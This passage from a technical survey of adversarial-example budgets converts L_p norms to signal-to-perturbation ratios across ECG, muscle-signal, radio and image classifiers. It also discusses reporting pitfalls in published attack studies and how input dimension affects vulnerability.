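A common remedy is to subtract each recording's mean and divide by its standard deviation, which gives it a mean of 0 and an RMS of 1. This is unit-energy normalisation applied after removing the mean, and an ε of 0.1 then guarantees an SPR of at least 20 dB. But the standard deviation measures everything in the recording, including drift. If the patient moves and slow drift triples the RMS, normalisation shrinks the heartbeats to a third of the size they would otherwise have, so the same ε is three times larger relative to them.

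### What clinicians notice in a heart tracing

Doctors read an ECG as a line on a chart, and small jagged changes stand out more on a line than in an image. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *ECGadv*, showed this by plotting the same two sets of numbers as curves and as grey-scale images. They argue that people judge the overall shape of a curve, which L_p norms do not describe, and propose measuring smoothness instead, using the variance of the differences between neighbouring entries of the perturbation δ.

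For δ = (0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4), the successive differences are all 0.1, so their variance is zero. For δ = (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1), the differences alternate between −0.2 and 0.2, and their variance is 0.036. The smooth perturbation scores better although it has 7.5 times the energy. A steady slope of any size and a constant shift both score zero, so the measure must be combined with a separate limit on size. Chen and colleagues kept the mean of the altered recording at 0 and its variance at 1 so that the classifier's normalisation would not remove the perturbation.

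They compared attacks that minimised this smoothness measure with attacks that minimised the squared L_2 norm. Both nearly always succeeded. Fifty-seven online workers without medical training saw each original with two altered versions, and in 81% of the comparisons most of them judged the smooth version closer to the original. Three cardiologists then classified 12 originals and 36 altered versions, and each gave every altered tracing the same diagnosis as its original. The cardiologists attributed the small changes to instrument noise. Even the L_2 versions, which had small peaks that a heart would hardly produce, kept their original diagnoses, so this test did not distinguish between the two measures. Cardiologists read the rhythm mainly from the intervals between the tall spikes, and most of the perturbation lay elsewhere.

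Requiring a perturbation to preserve the diagnosis is less strict than requiring it to be imperceptible. Han, Hu and colleagues (2019) tested both in *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms*. They attacked a network that sorts recordings from a single pair of electrodes into normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation (an irregular rhythm), other rhythms and noise. Ordinary PGD with an L_∞ limit of 10 left square steps, which no heart produces, in the tracing. They therefore replaced each value of the perturbation with a weighted average of its neighbours and optimised the attack through that averaging. An average cannot exceed the largest value it includes, so the smooth perturbation obeys the same limit of 10. They do not give the unit, but if it is microvolts, the limit is about 1% of a 1-millivolt heartbeat spike.

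The smooth attack changed the network's diagnosis for 74% of the test recordings that it had classified correctly. Two heart and medicine specialists compared 250 originals with their altered versions and judged, on average, that both recordings belonged to the same class in 246.5 pairs. When they tried to pick out the altered recording in each of 100 pairs, they were right 95% of the time with ordinary PGD and 62% with the smooth attack, compared with 50% for guessing.

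The two attacks had the same L_∞ limit, so the limit does not explain the difference in what the specialists saw. The smooth attack may have been harder to see partly because averaging cancels neighbouring changes of opposite sign and so makes the perturbation smaller. Han and colleagues call the smooth examples "invisible to human expert evaluation" in the published version of the study, *Deep learning models for electrocardiograms are susceptible to adversarial attack*, but the 62% result suggests that they were only hard to see.

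A doctor who sees a small irregularity in an ECG may not suspect an attack, because ordinary recordings contain many. *Translational maturity of artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography varies across cardiovascular diseases*, a review of AI tools for reading ECGs, lists movement, slow drift, poor contact and misplaced electrodes among the sources of distortion. A budget based on ordinary noise could therefore be large. But it would not guarantee that the correct diagnosis stays the same, since noise is an established cause of mistakes by both clinicians and software, as *Robustness of convolutional neural networks to physiological electrocardiogram noise* notes.

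### A muscle-signal attack with two limits

Xie (2025), in *Radio Adversarial Attacks on EMG-Based Gesture Recognition Networks*, used a radio transmitter to disrupt an armband that recognises hand gestures from muscle signals. The armband's wiring picks up the radio wave, and its amplifier turns part of the wave into a false muscle signal. An earlier attack on brain-signal devices overwhelmed the real signal with a false one. Xie calculated that doing the same to muscle signals would take 40 to 60 dB more power, and therefore designed a small perturbation for the specific network.

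The study states the budget both as an L_∞ limit of 1 to 10% of the muscle signal's amplitude and as an injection SNR, the power of the muscle signal divided by the power of the perturbation after the amplifier. Injection SNR is the same ratio as SPR, and Xie reports averages of 10 to 20 dB.

Whether the paper's amplitude limit is consistent with its reported SPR range depends on what "amplitude" means. If it means RMS, the SPR must be at least 40 dB for a 1% limit and 20 dB for a 10% limit, so a perturbation at 10 dB would exceed either limit. If it means the peak, and the peak is three times the RMS, a perturbation that stays at the 10% limit throughout has an SPR of about 10.5 dB, which is close to the reported range. The paper also gives ε = 8/255, the usual image bound, for calculating the perturbation, and elsewhere mentions 10 to 50% of the amplitude.

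The attacker can enforce ε on a computer before transmitting, but the injection SNR depends on transmit power, distance and the armband's wiring. With transmit power held constant, the attack reduced the network's accuracy from 97.8% to 58.3% when the transmitter was 1 metre away and to 86.4% at 3 metres. Random noise at the same power reduced accuracy to 75.2% at 1 metre, so the design of the perturbation accounted for a further drop of about 17 percentage points.

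Xie described the L_∞ limit as a condition for imperceptibility but did not ask anyone to inspect the signals. The wearer of a gesture armband does not normally see the muscle signal, and would notice the attack when the device responded to the wrong gesture.

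## Converting one budget into another

Converting an absolute norm into a power ratio requires knowing the number of entries n, the RMS of the input, and how the perturbation's energy is spread over the entries. A budget leaves the attacker some freedom over that spread, so most conversions give a bound instead of a single value.

### The formulas

Let R be the RMS of the input x, so that ‖x‖_2 = R√n. If no entry of δ exceeds ε in absolute value, the n squared entries add up to at most nε². The L_2 norm of δ is then at most ε√n, and its RMS is at most ε. This gives

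SPR ≥ 20 log₁₀(R / ε),

with equality when every entry moves by exactly ε.

An energy budget constrains single entries much more loosely. An attacker with an L_2 budget of r can put all of it into one entry, which then has magnitude r, or √n times the RMS of δ. In the four-sample example at the start, the spike has a peak of 0.2 and an RMS of 0.1.

The same reasoning covers the other norms. The table ignores any limits on the range of valid inputs.

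| Budget | Largest possible L_2 norm | Largest possible entry | Lowest possible SPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| L_∞ ≤ ε | ε√n | ε | 20 log₁₀(R / ε) |
| L_2 ≤ r | r | r | 20 log₁₀(R√n / r) |
| L_1 ≤ B | B | B | 20 log₁₀(R√n / B) |
| k entries, each up to c | c√k | c | 20 log₁₀(R√n / (c√k)) |
| SPR ≥ S | R√n · 10^(−S/20) | R√n · 10^(−S/20) | S |

A perturbation has the most energy under an L_∞ bound when it is spread evenly across all entries, and under an L_1 bound when it is concentrated in a single entry.

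For one specific perturbation, the peak-to-RMS ratio P turns the limit into an exact value:

SPR = 20 log₁₀(R / largest entry of δ) + 20 log₁₀ P.

P ranges from 1, for a flat perturbation, to √n, for a perturbation that changes a single entry. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 entries, so the last term ranges from 0 to 35 dB. Two perturbations that reach the same L_∞ limit can therefore differ in power by a factor of about 3,000.

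Carlini and Wagner's peak-relative level for audio needs the peak-to-RMS ratio of the recording as well:

SPR = −(peak-relative level) + 20 log₁₀ P_δ − 20 log₁₀ P_x.

The click in the audio example has a peak-relative level of −20 dB and a P_δ of 31.6 (30 dB), and the recording has a P_x of 10 (20 dB). The SPR is therefore 20 + 30 − 20 = 30 dB, which matches the direct calculation.

In all these formulas, I and Q values count as separate entries. The RMS of complex samples is √2 times the RMS of the separate values, which is why the radio formula for ε contains a √2.

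### What survives a conversion

The L_2 ball of radius ε√n contains every perturbation that an L_∞ bound of ε allows. The best L_2 attack is therefore at least as strong as the best L_∞ attack when both budgets allow the same maximum power. The L_∞ ball does not contain the L_2 ball, so the best L_∞ attack may be weaker.

The largest L_2 ball that fits inside the L_∞ cube has radius ε. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the cube contains an L_2 ball of radius 0.031 and fits inside one of radius 1.74. A proof of robustness at an L_2 radius of 1.74 therefore also covers L_∞ perturbations up to 8/255, but a proof for L_∞ at 8/255 guarantees robustness only for L_2 norms up to 0.031, which is 35 dB below 1.74. An L_∞ perturbation within 8/255 that fools the classifier also refutes a claim of robustness at an L_2 radius of 1.74.

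Converting an L_∞ budget to L_2 and back loosens it. For an L_∞ budget of 8/255, the enclosing L_2 ball has a radius of 1.74, and the L_∞ bound that encloses this ball is also 1.74, which is larger than the whole pixel range.

### Standard image budgets in decibels

The following values assume pixels between 0 and 1 and an RMS of 0.5 for photographs. MNIST digits are darker, with a pixel mean of 0.131 and a standard deviation of 0.308, which gives an RMS of √(0.131² + 0.308²) ≈ 0.335.

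| Budget | Assumed RMS of the image | Largest RMS of δ | Minimum SPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L_∞ 0.3 | 0.335 | 0.3 | 1 dB |
| CIFAR-10, L_∞ 8/255 | 0.5 | 0.031 | 24 dB |
| ImageNet, L_∞ 4/255 | 0.5 | 0.016 | 30 dB |
| CIFAR-10, L_2 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.009 | 35 dB |

The table gives the SPR of the strongest perturbation that each budget allows. An L_2 attack that uses its full radius has exactly this SPR, while an L_∞ attack that leaves some entries short of the limit has a higher one.

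The MNIST value applies before clipping to the valid pixel range. Most pixels in a digit are close to 0 or 1, so a change in the wrong direction takes them out of range. If the attack chose signs at random, clipping would remove nearly half of the changes and raise the SPR to about 4 dB, where the perturbation would still have 40% of the digit's power.

The SPR of an L_2 budget depends on the number of entries, unlike that of an L_∞ budget. An L_2 norm of 0.5 gives an SPR of 35 dB on a CIFAR-10 image and 52 dB on a 224 by 224 ImageNet photograph with the same RMS.

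### Mean brightness

Pixel values are never negative, so an image's RMS includes its average brightness. Radio and audio signals normally swing around zero and have almost no such constant part. The two contributions add as squares:

RMS² = mean² + standard deviation².

An image with an RMS of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25 has a mean of 0.433, which accounts for three quarters of the image's power. Subtracting the mean halves the RMS and lowers the SPR of an 8/255 perturbation from 24 dB to 18 dB, even though the image's details and the perturbation stay the same.

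For a comparison with radio, the value without the mean is usually fairer, since a uniform grey image carries no more information than a constant voltage. But brightness can matter to an image classifier, so there is no single correct choice. The definition of the mean also needs stating, because subtracting each image's own mean removes its overall brightness, whereas subtracting the dataset's mean leaves some of it in unusually dark or bright images.

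### Dark and bright images

A dataset's average RMS hides large differences between images. If each image's mean is not subtracted before computing its RMS, a fixed bound of 8/255 gives an SPR of 10 dB on a dark image with an RMS of 0.1 and 27 dB on a bright one with an RMS of 0.7, even though the perturbation has the same power in both cases.

Fixing the SPR at 24 dB would instead require a different ε for each image. It would be 1.6 steps of the 8-bit scale for the dark image and 11.3 for the bright one. An attack under this rule would be weaker than one with a fixed ε on dark images and stronger on bright ones, so the two rules could rank classifiers differently even if both rules had the same average power.

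### DeepFool's relative measure

Image researchers have sometimes used relative budgets too. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, look for the smallest perturbation that changes a classifier's answer and divide its L_2 norm by that of the image. They report the average of this ratio over the test set. For one image with ratio ρ,

SPR = −20 log₁₀ ρ.

If a classifier chooses between two classes by the sign of f(x) = w·x + b, the shortest step to the boundary is perpendicular to it and equals −f(x)w / ‖w‖_2². For a neural network, DeepFool approximates the network as linear around the current image, takes this step, and repeats until the predicted class changes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also lengthen the final perturbation by 2% to make sure it crosses the boundary, which raises its energy by less than 0.2 dB.

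They compared the result with FGSM. The decibel values below are conversions of their average ratios.

| Network and dataset | DeepFool ratio | SPR | FGSM ratio | SPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.20 | 14 dB | 1.0 | 0 dB |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.11 | 19 dB | 0.39 | 8 dB |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.030 | 30 dB | 0.13 | 18 dB |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 0.023 | 33 dB | 0.12 | 18 dB |
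| CaffeNet, ImageNet | 0.0027 | 51 dB | 0.035 | 29 dB |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.0019 | 54 dB | 0.047 | 27 dB |

The gap of 11 to 28 dB overstates DeepFool's advantage as a search method. DeepFool fits the size of the perturbation to each image, while Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues gave FGSM one ε for the whole dataset, the smallest that caused 90% of the images to be misclassified. Images that would have been misclassified at a much smaller ε still received the full amount. FGSM also changes every pixel by the same amount, which is inefficient when perturbation size is measured by the L_2 norm.

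Dividing by the image norm removes the arbitrary scale of the pixels, but the ratio still depends on whether the mean brightness was subtracted from x before computing ‖x‖_2. Averaging over images also introduces error. If one image fails at a ratio of 0.01 (40 dB) and another at 0.1 (20 dB), the average ratio is 0.055, which converts to 25 dB, whereas the average of the decibel values is 30 dB and the average power ratio gives 23 dB. The conversions in the table are therefore approximate.

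### Reporting traps

#### Total norm, norm per pixel and squared error

Athalye and colleagues list L_∞ limits of 0.031 and L_2 limits of 0.005 in the same column of a table. The L_∞ values are on a 0-to-1 scale, while the L_2 values, according to their definition, are root-mean-square (RMS) distortions normalised by the number of pixels. If the L_2 limit of 0.005 for ImageNet is an RMS, the SPR is 40 dB for an image with an RMS of 0.5. The total L_2 norm is then 2.6 at 299 by 299 pixels, the usual input size of the Inception v3 network they used. Treating 0.005 as the total norm would instead give an SPR of 94 dB.

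The figure of 0.005 also appears for a defence on MNIST, where it is hard to accept as an RMS because it would give an L_2 norm of 0.14. Szegedy and colleagues needed average norms of at least 1.6 to fool undefended networks. The norm is a more plausible 2.0 if 0.005 is a mean squared error, or 3.9 if it is the L_2 norm divided by the number of pixels instead of by the square root of that number.

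Gu and Rigazio (2014), in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, define distortion as the mean squared error,

(1/n) · Σ (x′_i − x_i)²,

where x′ is the altered image. They report averages from 0.084 to 0.098 for four ordinary MNIST networks. Under this definition, the RMS change would be about 0.3 and the SPR about 1 dB, so the perturbation would be nearly as strong as the digit. If the figures are really RMS values, the SPR is 11 to 12 dB. The RMS reading seems more likely, because Gu and Rigazio followed the procedure of Szegedy and colleagues, whose RMS averages ran from 0.058 to 0.14, and they describe the noise as tiny.

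Adding a training penalty that makes each layer less sensitive to small changes raised one network's average distortion from 0.084 to 0.107. That is a gain of 2.1 dB if the figures are RMS values and 1.1 dB if they are squared errors.

#### The scale of the input

A program may apply ε to raw pixel values, to pixels rescaled to between −1 and 1, or to standardised pixels (after subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation). An ε of 8/255 can therefore describe very different attacks, depending on the scale. The last column again assumes an RMS of 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale.

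| Scale on which the program applies ε = 8/255 | Change on the 0-to-1 scale | Minimum SPR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 8/255 | 24 dB |
| −1 to 1 | 4/255 | 30 dB |
| standardised, standard deviation 0.25 | 2/255 | 36 dB |
| 0 to 255 | 0.03/255 | 72 dB |

Goodfellow and colleagues used an ε of 0.1 on CIFAR-10 images with a standard deviation of about 0.5, which gives an SPR of 14 dB with the mean excluded. Applying the same ε to pixels between 0 and 1 with a standard deviation of 0.25 would give 8 dB, an attack with four times the relative power.

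Standardising can also change the shape of the budget. If it divides red, green and blue by different standard deviations, the same ε allows a different pixel change in each colour. The simplest remedy is to make standardisation the classifier's first step, so that the attack works on raw pixels. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) do this in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* and state every limit on the 0-to-1 scale.

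#### The same ε for different attacks

Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026), in *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, attacked small MNIST networks in three ways, each with a single step along the gradient g:

- FGSM adds ε · sign(g), so the RMS of δ is ε.
- Their L_2 attack adds ε · g / ‖g‖_2, so the L_2 norm is ε and the RMS is ε/28.
- Their L_∞ attack adds ε · g / ‖g‖_∞, so only the largest entry reaches ε.

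Before clipping, the L_2 attack has 29 dB less power than FGSM at the same ε. The difference between FGSM and the L_∞ attack depends on the gradient. For g = (3, 1, 1, 1) and ε = 0.1, FGSM adds 0.1 to every entry, while the L_∞ attack adds (0.1, 0.033, 0.033, 0.033). Both perturbations satisfy the same L_∞ bound, but the second has a third of the energy.

At equal ε, an undefended network lost 23.2 percentage points of accuracy to FGSM but only 5.5 to the L_∞ attack. Matching the attacks on nominal ε also distorted the comparison of defences. When each network faced the attack it had trained on, the one trained on the L_∞ attack looked the most robust. But against FGSM at the largest budget, its accuracy fell by 72 points, compared with 33 for a network trained on FGSM. Ismalej and colleagues acknowledge that they matched the attacks this way and suggest matching the applied magnitude in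 future work.

#### Total and mean L_1

Shirian and colleagues limit the total L_1 norm to 4 on CIFAR-10 and 20 on ImageNet. Two of the same researchers, Shirian and Vadaei (2026), limit the mean absolute change per entry to 4/255 on both datasets in a companion study, *Don't Waste the Noise*. Multiplying this mean by the number of entries gives a total L_1 norm of 48 on CIFAR-10 and about 2,360 on a 224 by 224 ImageNet photograph. These totals are 12 and 118 times as large as the limits in the first study, although the number 4 appears in both CIFAR-10 budgets.

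### Equal L_1 norms with different peaks and power

Even an exactly reported norm does not determine how a perturbation is distributed across the input. Shirian and colleagues measured how much this matters by also capping the change to any single colour value at c, then tightening that cap step by step while holding the L_1 budget fixed.

After each step, the attack projects the perturbation back into the set that satisfies both the L_1 budget and the per-entry cap. The projection shrinks every entry towards zero by the same amount λ, setting entries with magnitude below λ to zero, and then clips the result to the cap and the valid pixel range. A bisection search finds the λ that brings the sum of absolute values down to the L_1 budget.

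A cap also improves the conversion to energy. Each squared entry is at most c times its absolute value, so

‖δ‖_2² ≤ B · c.

If B = 4 on CIFAR-10 and only the pixel range limits each change, c is 1 and the L_2 norm can reach 2. A cap of 16/255 lowers the maximum to 0.50, which happens to match the usual L_2 bound.

The study measures a perturbation's spread by its effective support, ‖δ‖_1² / ‖δ‖_2², which is 4 for the flat four-sample perturbation and 1 for the spike. At equal L_1 norm, energy is inversely proportional to effective support. Shirian and colleagues took each successful capped perturbation from one of their attacks, measured its L_1 norm, and reran the attack on the same image with that norm as the budget instead of the cap. The SPR values below are calculated for a perturbation with the median effective support that uses the whole L_1 budget, on an image with an RMS of 0.5.

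| Dataset and cap | Median peak | Median effective support | SPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no cap | 0.306 | 37 | 33 dB |
| CIFAR-10, cap of 16/255 | 0.063 | 90 | 36 dB |
| ImageNet, no cap | 0.457 | 215 | 43 dB |
| ImageNet, cap of 4/255 | 0.016 | 1,770 | 52 dB |

On ImageNet, two perturbations with the same L_1 norm thus differed by a factor of 29 in peak and about 8 in energy, but only slightly in success. The uncapped attack also fooled the classifier on 99.3% of the CIFAR-10 images and 97.0% of the ImageNet images for which the capped attack had worked. Across 18 combinations of ordinary networks, datasets and attacks, attacks with caps of 32/255 or less retained a median of 97% of the uncapped success rate.

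Clipping a finished perturbation to fit a new budget is a poor test of that budget, because the attacker has to know the cap in advance. When Shirian and colleagues clipped finished CIFAR-10 perturbations to 16/255, one attack succeeded 47% of the time, compared with 92% when it respected the cap throughout. The success rate of a minimum-size attack, which stops just past the decision boundary, dropped from 92% to 4%.

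Their results also show that tightening a budget can raise the measured success rate, even though it cannot strengthen the best possible attack. Against a vision transformer on ImageNet, one attack succeeded on 63.5% of images without a cap and 78.8% with a cap of 32/255. The smaller set of allowed perturbations was evidently easier to search. In a similar case with another network, running the attack five times instead of once reduced the capped attack's lead from 4 points to 2. Likewise, the rule that an L_2 attack is at least as strong as an L_∞ attack at matched power holds for the best possible attacks, but not necessarily for the ones researchers run.

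Results varied more for adversarially trained networks. For two networks trained under L_∞ bounds, one attack kept less than 95% of its success under every cap tested. This is probably because such training protects against small changes spread over many pixels, so concentrated changes are more effective.

Shirian and Vadaei found a clearer difference in success when they attacked ten adversarially trained networks. All attacks had the same mean L_1 budget of 4/255 and a cap that varied around 12/255. Their attack rewards changes to the pixels to which the classifier's score for the correct class is most sensitive, and penalizes changes to the others. Its success rate was 2.5 to 17.7 percentage points higher than that of the best of three standard attacks adapted to the same limits. On average it used slightly less of the L_1 budget than the standard attacks, but its peak changes averaged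 16 to 17 steps of the 8-bit scale, compared with 11 to 14 for theirs.

Choosing sensitive pixels explains only part of the gain. On a CIFAR-10 network, the attack succeeded on 10.2% of images without the reward, 14.2% when the reward favoured random locations, and 19.6% when it favoured sensitive ones. Concentrating the perturbation therefore helped even at random locations. At equal L_1 norm, a more concentrated perturbation has more energy. With a uniform cap of 12/255, a perturbation that uses the whole L_1 budget can have an SPR from 25 to 30 dB on an image with an RMS of 0.5. Some of the attack's advantage might disappear if all the attacks had equal power.

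## Comparing attack strength across domains

Attacks whose budgets are in the same units may still differ in ways the units don't capture. Flowers and colleagues found that an ε of 0.079, or an SPR of 10 dB, pushed their radio modulation classifier's accuracy below random guessing. They noted that this ε is larger than the 0.007 used for the panda image, but that the two limits cannot be compared directly because the tasks are so different.

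### The panda and the radio signal

The table lists the differences. The photograph is assumed to have an RMS of 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale, and values in brackets exclude the mean brightness.

| | Radio | Panda |
|---|---|---|
| Published ε | 0.079 | 0.007 |
| Input scale | energy of 1 per symbol | pixels after GoogLeNet's conversion |
| ε as a share of the input's RMS | 32% | 0.8% (1.6%) |
| SPR | 10 dB | 42 dB (36 dB) |
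| Real input values | 256 | 150,528 |
| Possible labels | 11 | 1,000 |
| Success | accuracy over a test set below random guessing | one photograph misclassified |

The published ε for the radio signal is 11 times the ε for the panda photograph. Relative to each input's own RMS, the radio perturbation is 40 times as large, or 20 times if the photograph's mean brightness is excluded from its RMS. On the published scales, however, the panda perturbation has the larger total L_2 norm, 2.7 compared with 1.26 for the radio signal, because the photograph has 588 times as many entries. Either attack can therefore be called the stronger one, depending on the measure.

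The success criteria also differ. Fooling a classifier on one photograph is much easier than bringing its average accuracy below chance. The panda is better compared with the single 16-QAM signal that Flowers and colleagues' classifier began to mislabel just below 30 dB. On their scale, 30 dB is an ε of 0.0079, almost the same as the panda's. The values are close only because of the scale used, since the same perturbation has an ε of 0.022 at the classifier's input. In SPR, the panda's perturbation is still 12 dB weaker than the 16-QAM signal's, or 6 dB weaker excluding the mean brightness.

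Neither of these two numbers is a minimum. Goodfellow and colleagues did not search for the smallest change that would fool GoogLeNet. The number of labels may also affect the comparison, because a classifier with 1,000 labels has many more possible wrong answers, some of them close to the right one.

### Input size in a linear classifier

A linear classifier with the score w·x + b shows the effect of the number of inputs alone. For simplicity, let the weight vector w have an L_2 norm of 1.

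An attacker with energy E does best by pointing the whole perturbation along w, which shifts the score by √E. Random noise of the same energy has a variance of E/n in each of the n entries. Its effect on the score is a weighted sum of independent values, with variance

Σ w_i² · E/n = E/n,

so the typical shift is only √(E/n). For example, if w = (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and the energy is 0.04, the flat perturbation (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) shifts the score by 0.2 and noise typically shifts it by 0.1. The noise would need four times the energy to match the attack.

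In general, noise needs n times the energy, an advantage for the attacker of 10 log₁₀(n) dB.

| Input | n | Ratio of score shifts | Advantage over noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 complex radio samples | 256 | 16 | 24 dB |
| MNIST digit | 784 | 28 | 29 dB |
| CIFAR-10 image | 3,072 | 55 | 35 dB |
| 224 by 224 colour photograph | 150,528 | 388 | 52 dB |

Flowers and colleagues count at least 196,608 values for the photograph, from 256 by 256 pixels, which would add about 1 dB.

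For a given energy E, the attacker's shift in the score stays at √E as the input size n grows. Noise shifts the score less, because more of its energy falls in directions that do not affect the score. The attacker's advantage over noise therefore grows with n.

Under an L_∞ bound of ε, the score f(x) of a linear classifier with weights w can shift by at most ε‖w‖_1. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) gives the corresponding distance to the decision boundary for every L_p norm. An input x is |f(x)| / ‖w‖_1 away in L_∞, |f(x)| / ‖w‖_2 away in L_2 and |f(x)| / ‖w‖_∞ away in L_1.

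If the L_2 norm of w is 1, its L_1 norm ranges from 1, when only one weight is nonzero, to √n, when all the weights have equal magnitude. For a random w with large n, it is about 0.8√n. Changing every input entry by ε with random signs typically shifts the score by ε, while choosing the best signs shifts it by ε times the L_1 norm. Choosing the best signs therefore increases the typical shift by a factor between 1 and √n. For random weights and 256 input entries, the increase is about 22 dB.

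Franceschi and colleagues use the single-weight case to show that the number of inputs need not matter under L_∞. If w = (1, 0, …, 0), only the first entry affects the answer, so noise with a peak of ε can do as much damage as an attack with the same peak. In energy, however, the attack still has its full advantage of 10 log₁₀(n) dB, because the noise also fills the entries with zero weight. Appending more such entries to the input would increase this advantage without making the classifier easier to attack.

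### Repeating every pixel

Enlarging an image without adding information isolates the effect of n. Suppose every pixel appears k times and the classifier averages the copies, then proceeds as it did with the original image. The enlarged image shows the same thing, and the classifier gives the same answers.

If each pixel of an image is repeated k times and the classifier averages the copies, an attacker can fool it by repeating the old perturbation k times as well. The largest entry stays at ε, while the perturbation's energy grows by a factor of k and its L_2 norm by √k. The image's energy also grows by k, so the SPR does not change. For a linear classifier, averaging replaces each weight with k copies, each divided by k. The L_1 norm of the weights stays the same and their L_2 norm falls by √k, confirming that the smallest successful perturbation keeps its L_∞ norm and gains a factor of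 √k in L_2.

Enlarging a CIFAR-10 image from 32 by 32 to 224 by 224 pixels repeats every pixel 49 times.

| Measure of the smallest attack | Change after enlargement |
|---|---|
| L_∞ norm | none |
| SPR | none |
| L_2 norm | 7 times larger |
| L_1 norm | 49 times larger |
| Advantage over independent noise | 17 dB larger |

Enlarging the images changes neither the classifier's decisions nor the relative size of the perturbation. A tester with a fixed L_2 bound would still conclude that the enlarged images are much harder to attack. The attack's advantage over noise grows, because averaging 49 independent noise values cancels most of the noise, so a tester who measured that advantage would conclude that the attack had become far more effective.

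In Goodfellow and colleagues' formula for the shift in a linear score, εnm, the shift grows with n only if the average absolute weight m stays the same. Here m falls by a factor of k as n rises by the same factor, so the shift does not change.

Sampling a radio signal more often is the equivalent of repeating pixels in an image. At an SPR of 10 dB, doubling the rate from 8 to 16 samples per symbol lowers the ε of Flowers and colleagues from 0.079 to 0.056, because their scale fixes the energy per symbol. If every example is instead scaled to unit energy, repeating each sample k times leaves the L_2 norm of the smallest attack unchanged and divides its L_∞ norm by √k, the opposite of what happens with pixels. The normalisation therefore determines whether ε or the L_2 norm stays the same when the input size changes.

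### Whether high dimension causes vulnerability

The factor of √n also holds for many nonlinear classifiers. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that random noise needs an L_2 norm of about √n times the distance to the decision boundary to change the classifier's output, provided the boundary is nearly flat. They also showed that if an attacker is restricted to a random subspace of m dimensions, the smallest successful perturbation is about √(n/m) times the unrestricted one. With one hundredth of the dimensions, the attacker needs ten times the amplitude, or 20 dB more power.

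They tested this with two small networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and two larger ones for ImageNet, using 1,000 samples each. Dividing the measured ratio by √(n/m) should give 1. For subspaces with one hundredth of the dimensions, the averages ranged from 1.04 to 1.10. The standard deviation was 0.34 for the small MNIST network and 0.08 for VGG-19, an ImageNet network. They also restricted the attacker to combining scaled and shifted copies of a few words, which gave it about one dimension for every 228 in the image. The attack still fooled a network, and they describe the altered image as indistinguishable from the original.

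The proof is less secure for pure noise, where m = 1. It requires the boundary's radius of curvature to be at least 5n/m times the distance to the boundary, times a further constant. For a 224 by 224 photograph, that is more than 750,000 times the distance, which is hard to check. Fawzi and colleagues inspected two-dimensional slices of the boundary, which looked flat enough to meet the requirement for a subspace with a thousandth of the dimensions.

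Franceschi and colleagues measured how large random noise had to be to change the label on 1.5% of the noisy copies of an input. They fitted one constant to a linear MNIST classifier, then used it to predict VGG-19's results accurately on 200 ImageNet photographs. For noise measured in L_2, their estimate comes to about √n/2 times the adversarial distance, where n is the number of input values. With n = 150,528, that is a factor of about 200, or 46 dB.

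They then treated the rounding of pixel values as noise and predicted how coarsely VGG-19's inputs could be stored. The prediction was a good approximation in a test on 8,000 photographs, and most images kept their label even at 3 bits, despite obvious distortion. A network's ability to tolerate the loss of fine detail is therefore poor evidence that it can resist an attack, even one that changes only fine detail.

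The √n factor has been interpreted in two ways. Franceschi and colleagues describe earlier work as explaining why adversarial perturbations are so small: in a high-dimensional space, the distance to the boundary is tiny compared with the noise that a classifier tolerates. Fawzi and colleagues call the result a "blessing of dimensionality", since a classifier can tolerate a lot of noise even when the boundary is close. The theorem fixes only the ratio between the two distances, so it doesn't establish whether adding input dimensions brings the boundary closer or increases the noise that the classifier tolerates.

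Repeating pixels changes only the tolerance for noise, so a high input count alone is not enough to cause vulnerability. But larger inputs in practice usually contain new information, and a network trained on them may learn to use different features. This could bring the decision boundary closer, and only an experiment with trained networks can show whether it does.

### Radio inputs of different lengths

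Flowers and colleagues ran such an experiment. They trained three copies of a network to distinguish five modulation schemes. The copies differed only in input size, which was 128, 256 or 512 complex samples. All signals had eight samples per symbol, so the longer inputs contained more symbols. The simulated noise gave an E_s/N_0 between 0 and 20 dB, and the signals also had small errors in their centre frequency.

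Without an attack, longer inputs gave higher accuracy at every noise level. Under FGSM, the 512-sample network was the most accurate only when the SPR was above 55 dB, where the perturbation is extremely weak. Below 55 dB, the 256-sample network overtook it. Below 15 dB, the ranking had reversed, with the 128-sample network the most accurate and the 512-sample network the least.

The change at 55 dB may not mean much, because two networks with nearly equal accuracy can swap ranks because of a small difference. The complete reversal is stronger evidence, since it occurred at ratios common in radio papers and the network that did best in an ordinary test did worst under attack.

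Flowers and colleagues attribute this to the extra adversarial energy that enters a longer input, but that cannot be the whole reason, because at a fixed SPR the signal's energy grows by the same factor. A more likely explanation is that longer inputs make weak features useful. Suppose every entry contains a feature of size a in noise with a standard deviation of 1. Adding up n entries gives a total of na, with noise of √n, so the feature stands out by a√n standard deviations. For it to stand out by 2 standard deviations, a must be 0.125 with 256 real values, but only 0.0625 with 1,024. The longer input therefore lets a classifier rely on a feature half as strong, which an attacker can cancel with a perturbation half as large, using 6 dB less power.

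Resampling the 128-sample signals to 512 samples would test this explanation. The resampled inputs should be as vulnerable as the long recordings if dimension itself is the cause, but vulnerability should hardly change if the weak features are. Flowers and colleagues did not make this comparison, and they used only FGSM, which may not exploit the three networks equally well. They advise designers who expect attacks to weigh the accuracy gained from a longer input against the additional exposure, and this advice holds under either explanation.

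### Advantage over random noise

An attack can be compared with noise by measuring how much more power the noise needs to do the same damage to the same classifier. This ratio is appealing as a common measure for all domains because the input scale and the signal power cancel. In the radio test described earlier, noise needed 8 dB more power than FGSM.

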